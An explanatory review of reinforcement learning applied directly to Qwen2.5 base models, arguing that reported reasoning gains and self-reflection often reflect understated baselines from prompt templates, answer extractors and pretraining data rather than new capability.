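# Reasoning in Qwen Base Models Before Reinforcement Learning, and How to Read Results Obtained by Training Them

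## Reinforcement learning from a base model, and why Qwen was used

Developers build a large language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model is trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code to predict the next token. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. Given an exam question, it may answer it or continue with another question. Two more stages turn it into a chat assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

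In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek skipped the fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, a procedure now known as zero-RL. DeepSeek reported that the model began to write long solutions, recheck its own steps and abandon bad approaches, with no worked examples to copy. Other groups soon reported similar results on far smaller models, most of them from the Qwen2.5 family, which Alibaba had published the previous autumn. Several researchers then noticed that Qwen2.5 base models already rechecked their steps before any such training. This raised the question of whether reinforcement learning had produced the reasoning or brought out something the models had learned in pretraining.

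### One step of training

DeepSeek's approach uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which needs questions whose answers a program can check. This is why mathematics dominates this literature. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that produced the model R1-Zero.

Each step starts with 32 questions. Each question is placed in a fixed template that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant, and asks for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The model then writes 16 responses to each question, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the responses differ. A program extracts each final answer and compares it with the reference answer, or uses test cases instead for programming problems. A response gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not, plus a format reward for using the tags.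 The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the next step begins with the adjusted model. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps.

Nothing in the loop inspects the reasoning itself. A muddled derivation that lands on the right number earns as much as a clean one.

### The GRPO advantage and objective

The weight adjustment follows an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its central quantity is the advantage, which measures how well a response did against the others sampled for the same question. For $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$:

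$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two responses in a group of eight are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. If only one of the eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so a correct response gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training, which has a lot to do with the choice of Qwen.

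The advantage then goes into the objective that training maximises. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, write it out token by token:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right],\qquad J_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{KL}\Big)$$

Here $J_i$ is the contribution of response $i$ to the objective, and $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model, after some adjustment, now gives token $t$, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the response. The ratio starts at 1. Making the tokens of a correct response more likely raises $\rho A$, and therefore the objective.

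The clip limits this to keep one batch of samples from changing the model too much. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, a correct response from the example stops affecting the update once $\rho$ passes 1.2, because its term is then stuck at 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. A wrong response stops affecting it once $\rho$ falls below 0.8. The last term, weighted by a small $\beta$ (0.001 for R1-Zero), penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps. Two parts of this formula cause problems later. Dividing by $|o_i|$ affects how long the wrong answers grow, and the clip has a bias of its own.

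### What DeepSeek reported

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Accuracy on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from roughly 55% to 90%. Responses grew steadily longer, though the reward did not depend on length.

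They also counted how often the model's responses used ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". Three people drew up the list, and the total count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The best-known example is a single response to an algebra problem with nested square roots. Partway through, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start of its derivation. The published transcript breaks off before the answer, so readers can't tell whether the recheck helped.

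The word counts call for some caution even before looking at other models. Reflective words rose fivefold, so they were already present at the start, though not necessarily "wait". The spikes in "wait" also occur close to step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Guo and colleagues attribute a jump in both score and length at that step to the change. This doesn't show that the longer limit caused the spikes, but it makes them weaker evidence that the model's reasoning changed spontaneously.

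### The replications

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. Most university groups could not repeat that run exactly, so researchers tried the recipe on small models. TinyZero, by Pan and colleagues, applied it to a number puzzle called Countdown, while SimpleRL-Zero, by Zeng and colleagues, kept to mathematics problems. Both started from Qwen2.5 models.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a larger effort from the company StepFun and Tsinghua University, trained the Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 problems. It replaced GRPO with the older PPO, which has the same clipped form but estimates the advantage with a separately trained model. It also dropped the format reward and rewarded only correct answers. Scores and response lengths rose together, as they had for R1-Zero. DeepSeek had run a zero-RL experiment on the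 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Hu and colleagues report higher scores on three tests with a tenth of the training steps. In the 7B run, they saw the reward, the average length and the length of correct "reflection" responses all begin rising faster at around step 680, and they described this as emergent behaviour.

However, the same paper reports that, with its template, the base model already produced well-formatted responses with high probability before reinforcement learning. This surprised Hu and colleagues, and it is odd for a model that has supposedly learned only to continue text.

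The recipe has outlived the Qwen2.5 generation. *Ring-Zero* (2026) takes it to a trillion parameters, and "Emergent Reasoning" is still in the title.

### Why Qwen2.5

Researchers used Qwen partly because it was convenient. The Qwen Team released Qwen2.5 base models in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, five of them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). A student with one GPU and a company with a cluster could both find a model that fitted their hardware.

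The more interesting reason is that Qwen2.5 models could already produce correct answers before training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a correct answer that the model happens to produce. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight samples contains at least one correct answer about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34), and the other groups yield no signal. At a 30% success rate, 94% of groups contain a correct answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) took eight samples per question from several base models and checked whether any was right. Qwen2.5 models did best, ahead even of the far larger DeepSeek-V3-Base, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why most replications used them.

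Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, give an idea of how much the starting point mattered. They applied one simple recipe (GRPO, a reward of 1 or 0, about 8,000 problems) to ten base models, partly because they suspected that Qwen2.5 was unrepresentative. These are some of the scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Base model | Before training | After training |
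|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.1-7B | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 19.4 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 78.2 |

The comparison is imperfect because Zeng and colleagues gave some models a simpler prompt, but Llama still performed far worse after training than Qwen had before it. A group hoping to show impressive reasoning from a small model on a small budget would choose Qwen, so the evidence for emergent reasoning accumulated on the model family that needed the least help from training.

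### What Alibaba disclosed about the pretraining data

Alibaba's technical reports partly explain why a 7-billion-parameter base model is this good at mathematics. The Qwen Team says it pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for the previous generation, and included the data gathered for two specialist models, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder. The team also added synthetic text, especially in mathematics, code and general knowledge. It generated this text with two chat models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, and filtered the output with models trained to score quality.

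Yang and colleagues give more detail for the mathematics models. They collected mathematical web pages, code, encyclopedias and exam questions, then gave the good material to Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which extracted and cleaned up question-and-answer pairs and wrote new ones. The resulting corpus of 700 billion tokens was used for the Qwen2-Math base models. For Qwen2.5-Math, they had the chat version of the largest Qwen2-Math model write more material and added further web pages, books and code, bringing the corpus to over a trillion tokens. Qwen2.5-Math continued pretraining on this corpus from the general Qwen2.5 base models, so it was trained on the synthetic mathematics in addition to whatever Qwen2.5 had already learned. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 55.4 on MATH, above the 53.8 of Llama-3.1-405B, a model more than fifty times its size.

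Neither report gives the share of pretraining text that was synthetic, so an outsider can't tell whether chat models wrote one percent of the mathematics or half of it. Yang and colleagues say they removed pretraining text that overlapped with tests such as GSM8K and MATH by searching for shared runs of thirteen words or symbols, though this doesn't establish how well such a filter works.

Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, one of the models that generated the synthetic text, had itself gone through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. The base models' pretraining data therefore contains solutions written by a model that had already had reinforcement learning on mathematics. A researcher who applies zero-RL to Qwen2.5-Math skips supervised fine-tuning at that stage, but the base model was pretrained partly on text from a model that had been fine-tuned.

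DeepSeek-V3-Base is a somewhat cleaner case. Guo and colleagues say that they trained it only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but they also say that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models.

### The tests

Nearly all of these studies report scores on the same few benchmarks:

- GSM8K: grade-school word problems that need a few steps of arithmetic.
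- MATH: competition problems in five levels of difficulty. MATH-500, the usual test, is a fixed subset of 500.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, thirty problems a year with whole-number answers. One extra problem solved moves the score by 3.3 points. Students sat the 2025 edition after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5, so those problems cannot be in its pretraining data.
- AMC: the American Mathematics Competitions, an easier round that feeds into the AIME.
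- Minerva Math: university-level questions in mathematics and the sciences.
- OlympiadBench: problems at the level of international olympiads.
- GPQA Diamond: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
- Countdown: a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to hit a target.

Scores are usually reported as pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct, so the eight-sample measurement by Liu and colleagues is pass@8.

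### The claim under test

The claim is that zero-RL creates reasoning behaviour the base model lacked. The rival account, elicitation, is that training makes the model do more often, or more reliably, what it could already do.

*DeepSeek-R1* contains support for both accounts. Guo and colleagues write of "the emergence of novel reasoning capabilities" and of a model that develops its problem-solving strategies autonomously. In their conclusion, though, they write that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". Their appendix comes very close to the elicitation account, although they are the people most associated with the other one. They explain there that DeepSeek-V3-Base had seen so much mathematics and code in pretraining that it could already generate plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen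 the good ones.

Accuracy, response length and the frequency of "wait" could all rise during training whether reinforcement learning creates the behaviour or only elicits it, so plotting them can't settle the question. The difference should show at step 0, before any reinforcement learning. If training creates the behaviour, the base model should not show it under any reasonable prompt, however many times it is sampled. If training only elicits it, a suitable prompt or a few extra samples should bring it out.

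## Measuring the base model before any training

The step-0 score in a zero-RL paper is the share of questions the base model answers correctly before any training. It depends on the text around each question, the rule for choosing tokens, the length limit, and the program that finds the answer in the response. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores from 0 to 69% on the same 500 problems when only the text around the question changes.

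The text around a question can greatly change a base model's score because it changes which continuation is most likely. A line that introduces a helpful assistant makes a solution the most likely text to follow a question. A template can make a solution less likely if it wraps the question in markup that rarely preceded solutions in the pretraining text. A low score can therefore mean either that the model can't solve the problems or only that the prompt didn't lead to a solution. Trying several prompts is the easiest way to tell which.

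### Answering or continuing

Liu and colleagues compared three prompts. The first was DeepSeek's R1 template, which sets up a conversation between a user and an assistant and uses tags. The second was the Qwen-Math template, which uses the special markers of Alibaba's chat format and asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box. The third was the question alone.

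They gave six base models 500 questions from the MATH training set and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether each response tried to answer. The judge's instructions count wrong or unfinished answers as attempts, so the rate measures how often a model tries to answer and is little evidence of its mathematical ability.

The Qwen2.5 models did best with no template, answering 100% of the questions. The Llama and DeepSeek models needed the R1 template to answer more of them. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered the fewest without a template, which led Liu and colleagues to call it "a nearly pure base model". The R1 template was therefore a sensible choice for DeepSeek's own model, but a group that copies it along with the algorithm for Qwen2.5-Math may start from an artificially low score.

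### Scores under four prompts

Liu and colleagues then scored two Qwen2.5-Math models on AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. They used greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, and allowed 3,000 tokens per response. They added a fourth condition that put four solved problems before the question, which is the traditional way to evaluate a base model.

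| Text around the question | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average of five tests | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-Math template | 50.6 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 24.2 |
| Four worked examples | 61.6 | 23.8 | 50.4 | 19.7 |
| No template | 69.0 | 38.2 | 61.8 | 33.1 |

(The published table prints 0.2 for the 7B model on AIME 2024 without a template. A test of thirty problems can't produce that score, and the average of 38.2 only works out if the figure is 20.0.)

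The model solves 345 of 500 problems when given only the question, so its zero with the R1 template, which adds a paragraph about tags before the question, doesn't mean it has lost all its mathematical ability. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model stopped answering, rambled, or wrote its answers where the grading program didn't look. In any of these cases, the R1 template would be useless for measuring this model's ability.

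The two middle rows are harder to rank. Worked examples score 11 points higher than the Qwen-Math template on MATH-500 but lower on the five-test average. Dropping the template beats both, and for the 7B model it gives an average about 60% higher than worked examples do. One would expect the reverse, since a model trained only to continue text should benefit from examples to imitate.

### Why a bare question is enough

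Alibaba had chat models write question-and-answer pairs for the pretraining data. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that Alibaba joined each question directly to its answer and pretrained on the combined text. A model trained this way would learn to produce a solution when given only a question. If this is right, they write, the base models are "already SFT-like without templates", where SFT means supervised fine-tuning.

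The hypothesis also fits the poor results with chat markup, because joined pairs would teach the model what an assistant writes but not the markers that surround an assistant's turn.

The 100% answering rate doesn't prove this hypothesis. Many web pages print a competition problem directly above its solution, so ordinary web text could teach the same habit. Liu and colleagues also asked only mathematics questions, so it is unclear whether the Qwen2.5 base models would answer a bare history question as reliably. Confirming the hypothesis directly would require inspecting Alibaba's pretraining files. Failing that, someone could pretrain two copies of a model on the same material, keeping each question with its answer for one copy and scattering the questions and answers for the other, and then give both bare questions. If the hypothesis is right, only the first would answer nearly every time.

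Liu and colleagues did part of this with Llama-3.2-3B. They took a version with extra mathematical pretraining and pretrained it further on NuminaMath-1.5, a public collection of competition problems, with each question joined to its solution. This lowered its MATH-500 score before reinforcement learning from 18.4 to 0.6. After reinforcement learning it scored 50.0, against 38.0 for the version not trained on the joined pairs. They used the R1 template for reinforcement learning. If they also used it to score the starting models, the drop to 0.6 closely resembles the zero that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores under the same template.

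That is suggestive, but the joined pairs also gave the model more mathematics to learn from, which alone could explain the higher final score. The results table has no template-free score for the Llama model either, which would show whether joined pairs teach a model to answer bare questions.

### Training that repairs the prompt

If a template hides a model's ability, reinforcement learning can restore that ability and appear to have created it. Liu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under each of the three prompts, using a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation. They repeated this on four sets of questions, ranging from 2,000 basic algebra problems to a mixed set of 57,000.

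The model's average scores before training differed widely between prompts, as the table above shows, but after training on a suitable set of questions it could reach roughly 40% on the five-test average with every prompt. The apparent gain is therefore about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen-Math template and 7 with no template, and an abstract could truthfully report any of the three. Liu and colleagues conclude that the template destroys the model's capability and training then reconstructs it, and they advise more caution about claims of huge gains from reinforcement learning alone.

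Comparing training question sets gives further evidence of what the base model could already do. Under the R1 template, accuracy levelled off lower when the question set was narrow, presumably because training had more to rebuild. Under the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM8K gave the best final score and nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder tests. Grade-school arithmetic can't have taught the model competition mathematics. It's far more plausible that the model already knew the mathematics and that these easy problems rewarded it for solving questions in this format.

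Part of the gain remains when measured against a better baseline. Liu and colleagues' best 7B model, trained with correct rewards under the Qwen-Math template, scored 80.0 on MATH-500. That is 29.4 points above the base model with the same template and 11.0 points above the base model with no template. The smaller gain, equal to 55 more problems solved, is the better estimate of what training added.

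### An irrelevant prompt worth 19 points

The effect isn't limited to a choice between a chat format and none. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B five different prompts and recorded both its accuracy on MATH-500 and the share of responses from which a program could read an answer:

| Prompt | MATH-500 | Readable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default instruction | 49.4 | 78.9 |
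| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| Longer prompt from an evaluation study | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

The placeholder text is "Lorem ipsum" pseudo-Latin, which the typesetting system LaTeX can generate to fill a page. It contains no information about mathematics or the expected format. The Spurious Rewards team announced the 19.4-point improvement over Qwen's default prompt in a blog post and asked whether it was a feature or a bug.

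Readable answers explain only part of the effect. The "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default instruction but scored 6.4 points higher. The longer prompt made 93.1% of answers readable but scored 7.2 points lower than the pseudo-Latin. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the model's sensitivity to whatever comes before the question, which describes the effect more than it explains it. They also found that other random filler doesn't always help, so the 68.8% score came from a lucky prompt and is a poor official baseline. It still shows that the untrained model can score that high on this test.

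Shao and colleagues also note that Qwen2.5-Math's chat template inserts its default system prompt (the instruction that comes before the user's turn) when the researcher supplies none. Code that appears to send the model only a question may therefore also send this default, which is the weakest prompt in the table.

Larger and more general models have the same problem. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that the choice of template significantly changes the scores of Qwen2.5-32B-Base, and its comparison uses no template for that model.

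### Understated baselines in published papers

This matters because papers often haven't reported the better starting scores. Zeng and colleagues report that the general Qwen2.5-7B scores 64.6 on MATH-500 before training, while Shao and colleagues, using another prompt, report 41.6 for the same model. This 23-point gap is larger than many of the gains that papers in this area report.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reran some of the spurious-reward experiments and suspected that the base model's starting score was too low. They scored the untrained models with greedy decoding and as an average over 16 sampled answers, each with and without Alibaba's official chat template. Both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored markedly lower with the template. Their explanation is that Alibaba wrapped the data for the instruct (chat) versions in this template but never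 pretrained the base versions on it.

Wu and colleagues then added the template-free greedy score to the training curves as a reference line. They write that most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain is adaptation to the template, and that the curves merely converge to that line. This fits the other evidence on random rewards well, but it looks too strong for correct rewards, given that Liu and colleagues reached 80.0 from a template-free score of 69.0. Wu and colleagues also interpret the convergence as recall of memorised answers, but that depends on a separate test of whether the model had seen the questions.

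Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, checked seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, one on training with a single example, and three on rewarding a model for its own confidence. They compared each paper's starting scores with Alibaba's official figures or with a standardised re-evaluation. In most of the seven, the reported baseline was far too low, and in several the trained model scored below the properly measured base model. They suspect mundane causes: the wrong format, answers that the grading program failed to find, an unsuitable sampling temperature (how randomly the model picks tokens), different token limits, and no worked examples. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, they give a baseline of 64.3, compared with 49 in *Spurious Rewards*.

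Some of their comparisons are between a trained model without worked examples in its prompt and a base model with them. They concede that this isn't fully fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a baseline that requires no training.

When Chandak and colleagues posted their audit on LessWrong, a reader asked why they doubted the score of 49, since Alibaba itself reported only 55.4 for this model with four worked examples. They replied that 55.4 is a score on the full MATH test, while *Spurious Rewards* uses the 500-question subset. Liu and colleagues measured 61.6 on that subset, also with four worked examples, which supports the reply.

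The reader's other, stronger objection was that a better evaluation might add the same 15 points to the trained model, so the gain would survive. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should re-score both models in one set-up, but said that, to their knowledge, the papers had released no trained weights. The reader came to think that the papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions, rather than that they were wrong.

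Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately under Qwen's default instruction, "Math Problem:" and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt. The starting scores ranged from 49.4 to 63.2, but the trained models reached similar scores, so the gain from training was smaller when the prompt gave a higher baseline. This is some evidence against the idea that a better prompt raises scores equally before and after training. It isn't a direct test, because each prompt had its own training run and nobody scored a single trained model under all three.

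### A random-reward run, measured twice

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by a coin toss, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, from 49.4 to 70.8. That final score is 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500, above the 69.0 that Liu and colleagues measured for the same base model with no template.

The two figures come from different evaluation set-ups, so the 1.8-point difference isn't a measured gain. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's default instruction and the standard evaluation settings of a public training library, while Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding with a limit of 3,000 tokens. Under nominally the same Qwen instruction, the two groups got 49.4 and 50.6, so the set-up alone can move the score by a point or so. For a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error from sampling 500 questions is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points, so a gain of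 1.8 points is indistinguishable from zero.

The placeholder prompt allows the same comparison within one laboratory. The base model scored 68.8 with it, only 2.0 points below 70.8. Measured from 68.8, a run with correct rewards, which ended near 78.5, still gains almost 10 points. However, the placeholder was the best of several prompts, and the trained model might also do better with a different one. Addressing both problems would require searching for a good prompt for each model on a separate set of questions.

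In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues kept the figure of 21.4 in the abstract. They added a warning that large gains on Qwen models can come from random rewards "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Gains that come from answer format

The answer extractor, the program that picks the final answer out of the response, can also hide ability in the base model. Each evaluation library has its own extractor.

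The choice of format affects training as well as scoring. Qwen Pilot (2026), a group at Alibaba, reproduced zero-RL training on the Qwen2.5-32B base model. Some recipes require a last line that begins with "Answer:", but the base model naturally puts its result in `\boxed{}`. The group reports that this mismatch adds "significant syntactic friction", and that prompts closer to the model's earlier training data give noticeably more stable reasoning. Because Alibaba built the model, this report is useful confirmation that the base models already have a preferred format before RL training.

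Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of a reported gain can come from the extractor alone. This matters for claims that training on mathematics improves a model elsewhere, because researchers usually support them with multiple-choice tests on other subjects. Lyu generated responses from models that other groups had already trained with reinforcement learning and from their base models, then ran two kinds of extractor on the same responses. The first came from public evaluation code. The second was Lyu's own and accepted a clearly stated answer whether it was in a box or in the text.

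One of his examples is a school science question about a runner's average speed. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ends its response by stating that the correct answer is B. The version trained by Zeng and colleagues ends with B in a box. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, such an extractor reports that training raised accuracy by 30.6 points. Lyu's extractor finds a gain of 9.8 in the same responses. He calls the difference of 20.8 points the format gain, and its share of the reported gain is:

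$$\text{format share}=\frac{g_{\text{reported}}-g_{\text{fixed}}}{g_{\text{reported}}}=\frac{30.6-9.8}{30.6}=68\%$$

where $g_{\text{reported}}$ is the gain according to the public extractor and $g_{\text{fixed}}$ is the gain according to his own.

He pooled 46 such comparisons from four pairs of 7B base and trained models, on ARC-Challenge and two broad tests of academic knowledge. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with his, and the pooled format share was 82%. The gains differed because the trained models boxed their answers more often. Among responses with an answer his extractor could read, 58.3% of the trained models' responses contained a box, compared with 26.6% of the base models'.

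Lyu wrote the extractor that produced this result, so he also had language models read 2,720 of the responses without showing them the correct answers. The format share was 77% by their readings. It stayed between 75% and 87% when he changed his other choices one at a time. No person has read the responses.

Lyu acknowledges that the result has limits. On mathematics tests such as MATH-500 and GSM8K, base and trained models both box nearly all their readable answers, and a box-only extractor shows almost no format gain, so format doesn't explain the MATH-500 scores above. For the one larger model with a gain to analyse, Qwen2.5-32B trained with a different recipe, the format share was 2.1%, with a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. That base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Lyu also used his own prompts, so the 82% is not an estimate for the figures that Zeng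 and colleagues published. Their evaluation script came from Qwen2.5-Math's code, which also accepts answer letters outside boxes. On the ARC-Challenge responses, that code gives a gain of 1.0 point, compared with 30.6 for the box-only extractors.

### What a fair baseline must fix

A paper that claims a gain over a base model should settle the following before training starts, and apply the same settings to the trained model:

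- The prompt. Score the base model with no template, with the developer's template, with worked examples and with the template used in training. Choose the best one on questions outside the test, and report all the scores. Check what the software actually sends, including any automatic system prompt.
- The decoding rule. Greedy decoding and an average over samples are different measurements. Anyone who samples should state the temperature and the number of samples.
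- The token limit. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on responses from DeepSeek-R1, scored 60.1 on MATH-500 with 3,000 tokens and 88.1 with 8,000, according to Liu and colleagues. A limit that suits a base model's short solutions can cut off a trained model's long ones, and the Qwen2.5-Math base models can handle only about 4,000 tokens in total.
- The questions. MATH and MATH-500 give different scores for the same model, as the LessWrong exchange showed.
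- The extractor. Lyu recommends naming it, reporting how often it finds any answer in the base model's responses, and scoring the same responses again with another extractor that reads answers in the text as well as in boxes. None of this requires a new training run.
- The evidence. Chandak and colleagues ask for the trained weights and every individual response, so that an outsider can re-score both models.

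## Counting self-reflection before and after training

DeepSeek's evidence that training led R1-Zero to express doubt about its own steps consists mostly of word counts, which need a step-0 baseline as much as scores do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, reported that Qwen base models recheck their work before any reinforcement learning. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, reported that the same family of models almost never writes "wait". Both findings can be correct because the two groups counted different things.

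### A word, a recheck and a correction

Researchers use "self-reflection" for at least three things. The easiest to count is a word such as "wait" or "recheck". Another is rechecking, in which the model goes back to an earlier step and works on it again, with or without such a word. The third is correction, a recheck that replaces a wrong result with a right one.

Reflection words, rechecks and corrections can each appear without the others. In a problem about a bus queue, "wait" may have nothing to do with rechecking. A model can confirm a sum by a second method without using any of the words being counted. It can also recheck a step at length, declare it correct, and still be wrong. Most published counts are of words, which a simple program can count. Spotting a recheck takes a human reader or a language model acting as judge, and finding a correction requires comparing the results before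 and after the recheck.

Some studies count questions with at least one reflective response instead of counting the reflective responses themselves, which makes a rare behaviour look more common than it is. If a model rechecks its work in 1% of its responses and writes eight responses per question, then 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7% of the questions will show reflection.

### Rechecking phrases in base models

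Liu and colleagues, at Sea AI Lab in Singapore, published their pilot study in February 2025, within weeks of DeepSeek's report. They gave several base models 500 questions from the MATH training set, spread evenly over subjects and difficulty levels. Each model wrote eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, or 40,000 responses in all. The group tried both the R1 template and a Qwen chat format, and kept the one that each model followed better. These are the phrases they found:

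| Base model | Phrases that signal a recheck |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math | rethink, recheck, try again, let's correct it, verify the steps again |
| Rho-Math-7B (Microsoft) | recheck, re-evaluate, check again, try again |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | let's try again, let's think again |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none |

People checked the list of phrases, and the group removed "wait" and similar words because a base model may write them while rambling. The Qwen2.5 models used the remaining phrases most often. Rechecking tended to become more frequent at higher temperatures, where sampling picks unlikely continuations more often. The group also gave the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B an example question from a blog post by Zeng and colleagues about their trained model, and the base model already corrected itself.

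Searching for a list of phrases can show whether self-reflection exists before training, but the detailed results depend on which phrases are included. Six weeks later, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues searched for fifteen phrases and found that Llama models often wrote "think again". This time they left out "try again" as well as "wait", because both had produced too many false positives.

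Even a careful list of phrases can produce false matches. One response matched "check again" only because it described a search procedure in which you try a value of k, increase it, and check again. The group therefore also had GPT-4o-mini judge the responses and cross-checked the two methods. The judge made different mistakes, such as flagging a response that stepped from 496 down to 492 while looking for a number divisible by both 3 and 4, which is ordinary searching. The methods also aren't fully independent, since the judge's instructions give the same fifteen phrases as examples of reflection.

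### Superficial self-reflection

In responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Liu and colleagues saw four types of recheck:

- The model confirms an answer that was already right.
- The model repairs an answer that was wrong.
- The model spoils an answer that was right. In one example it had x = 12, reconsidered, and introduced the wrong value x = 4.
- The model rechecks over and over without ever producing a usable answer.

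They call a recheck superficial if it changes a right answer to a wrong one or never reaches a usable answer. They counted rechecking phrases in the right and wrong responses of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Across temperatures, most of the phrases appeared in wrong responses, and the researchers concluded that base models are prone to superficial self-reflection.

With the Qwen-Math template, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gets only about a third of MATH-500 right. If it rechecked at random, with no effect on its answers, about two thirds of the rechecks would still be in wrong responses. Repetitive responses push the share higher because a single one can contain the same phrase many times. So the count doesn't show that rechecking does harm, only that the number of times a base model writes "recheck" is a poor measure of how often it fixes a mistake.

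*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports spontaneous self-reflection in about 0.6% of cases for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500. Its printed example, probably unintentionally, shows that a model can recheck its work and still get the wrong answer. The example is a competition problem about a sequence whose thirteenth term is 2016. At step 8 the model starts to "reconsider" how the terms relate, but it finally gives the first term as 2. The correct answer is 504 (the sequence begins 504, 588, 686, 784).

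### DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero

These were small models, whereas R1-Zero started from the far larger DeepSeek-V3-Base. Liu and colleagues hosted that model themselves and gave it 500 MATH questions with the R1 template. It also rechecked its work, writing "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." in a problem about Pascal's triangle. In another response it wrote "Aha!" before applying a trigonometric formula.

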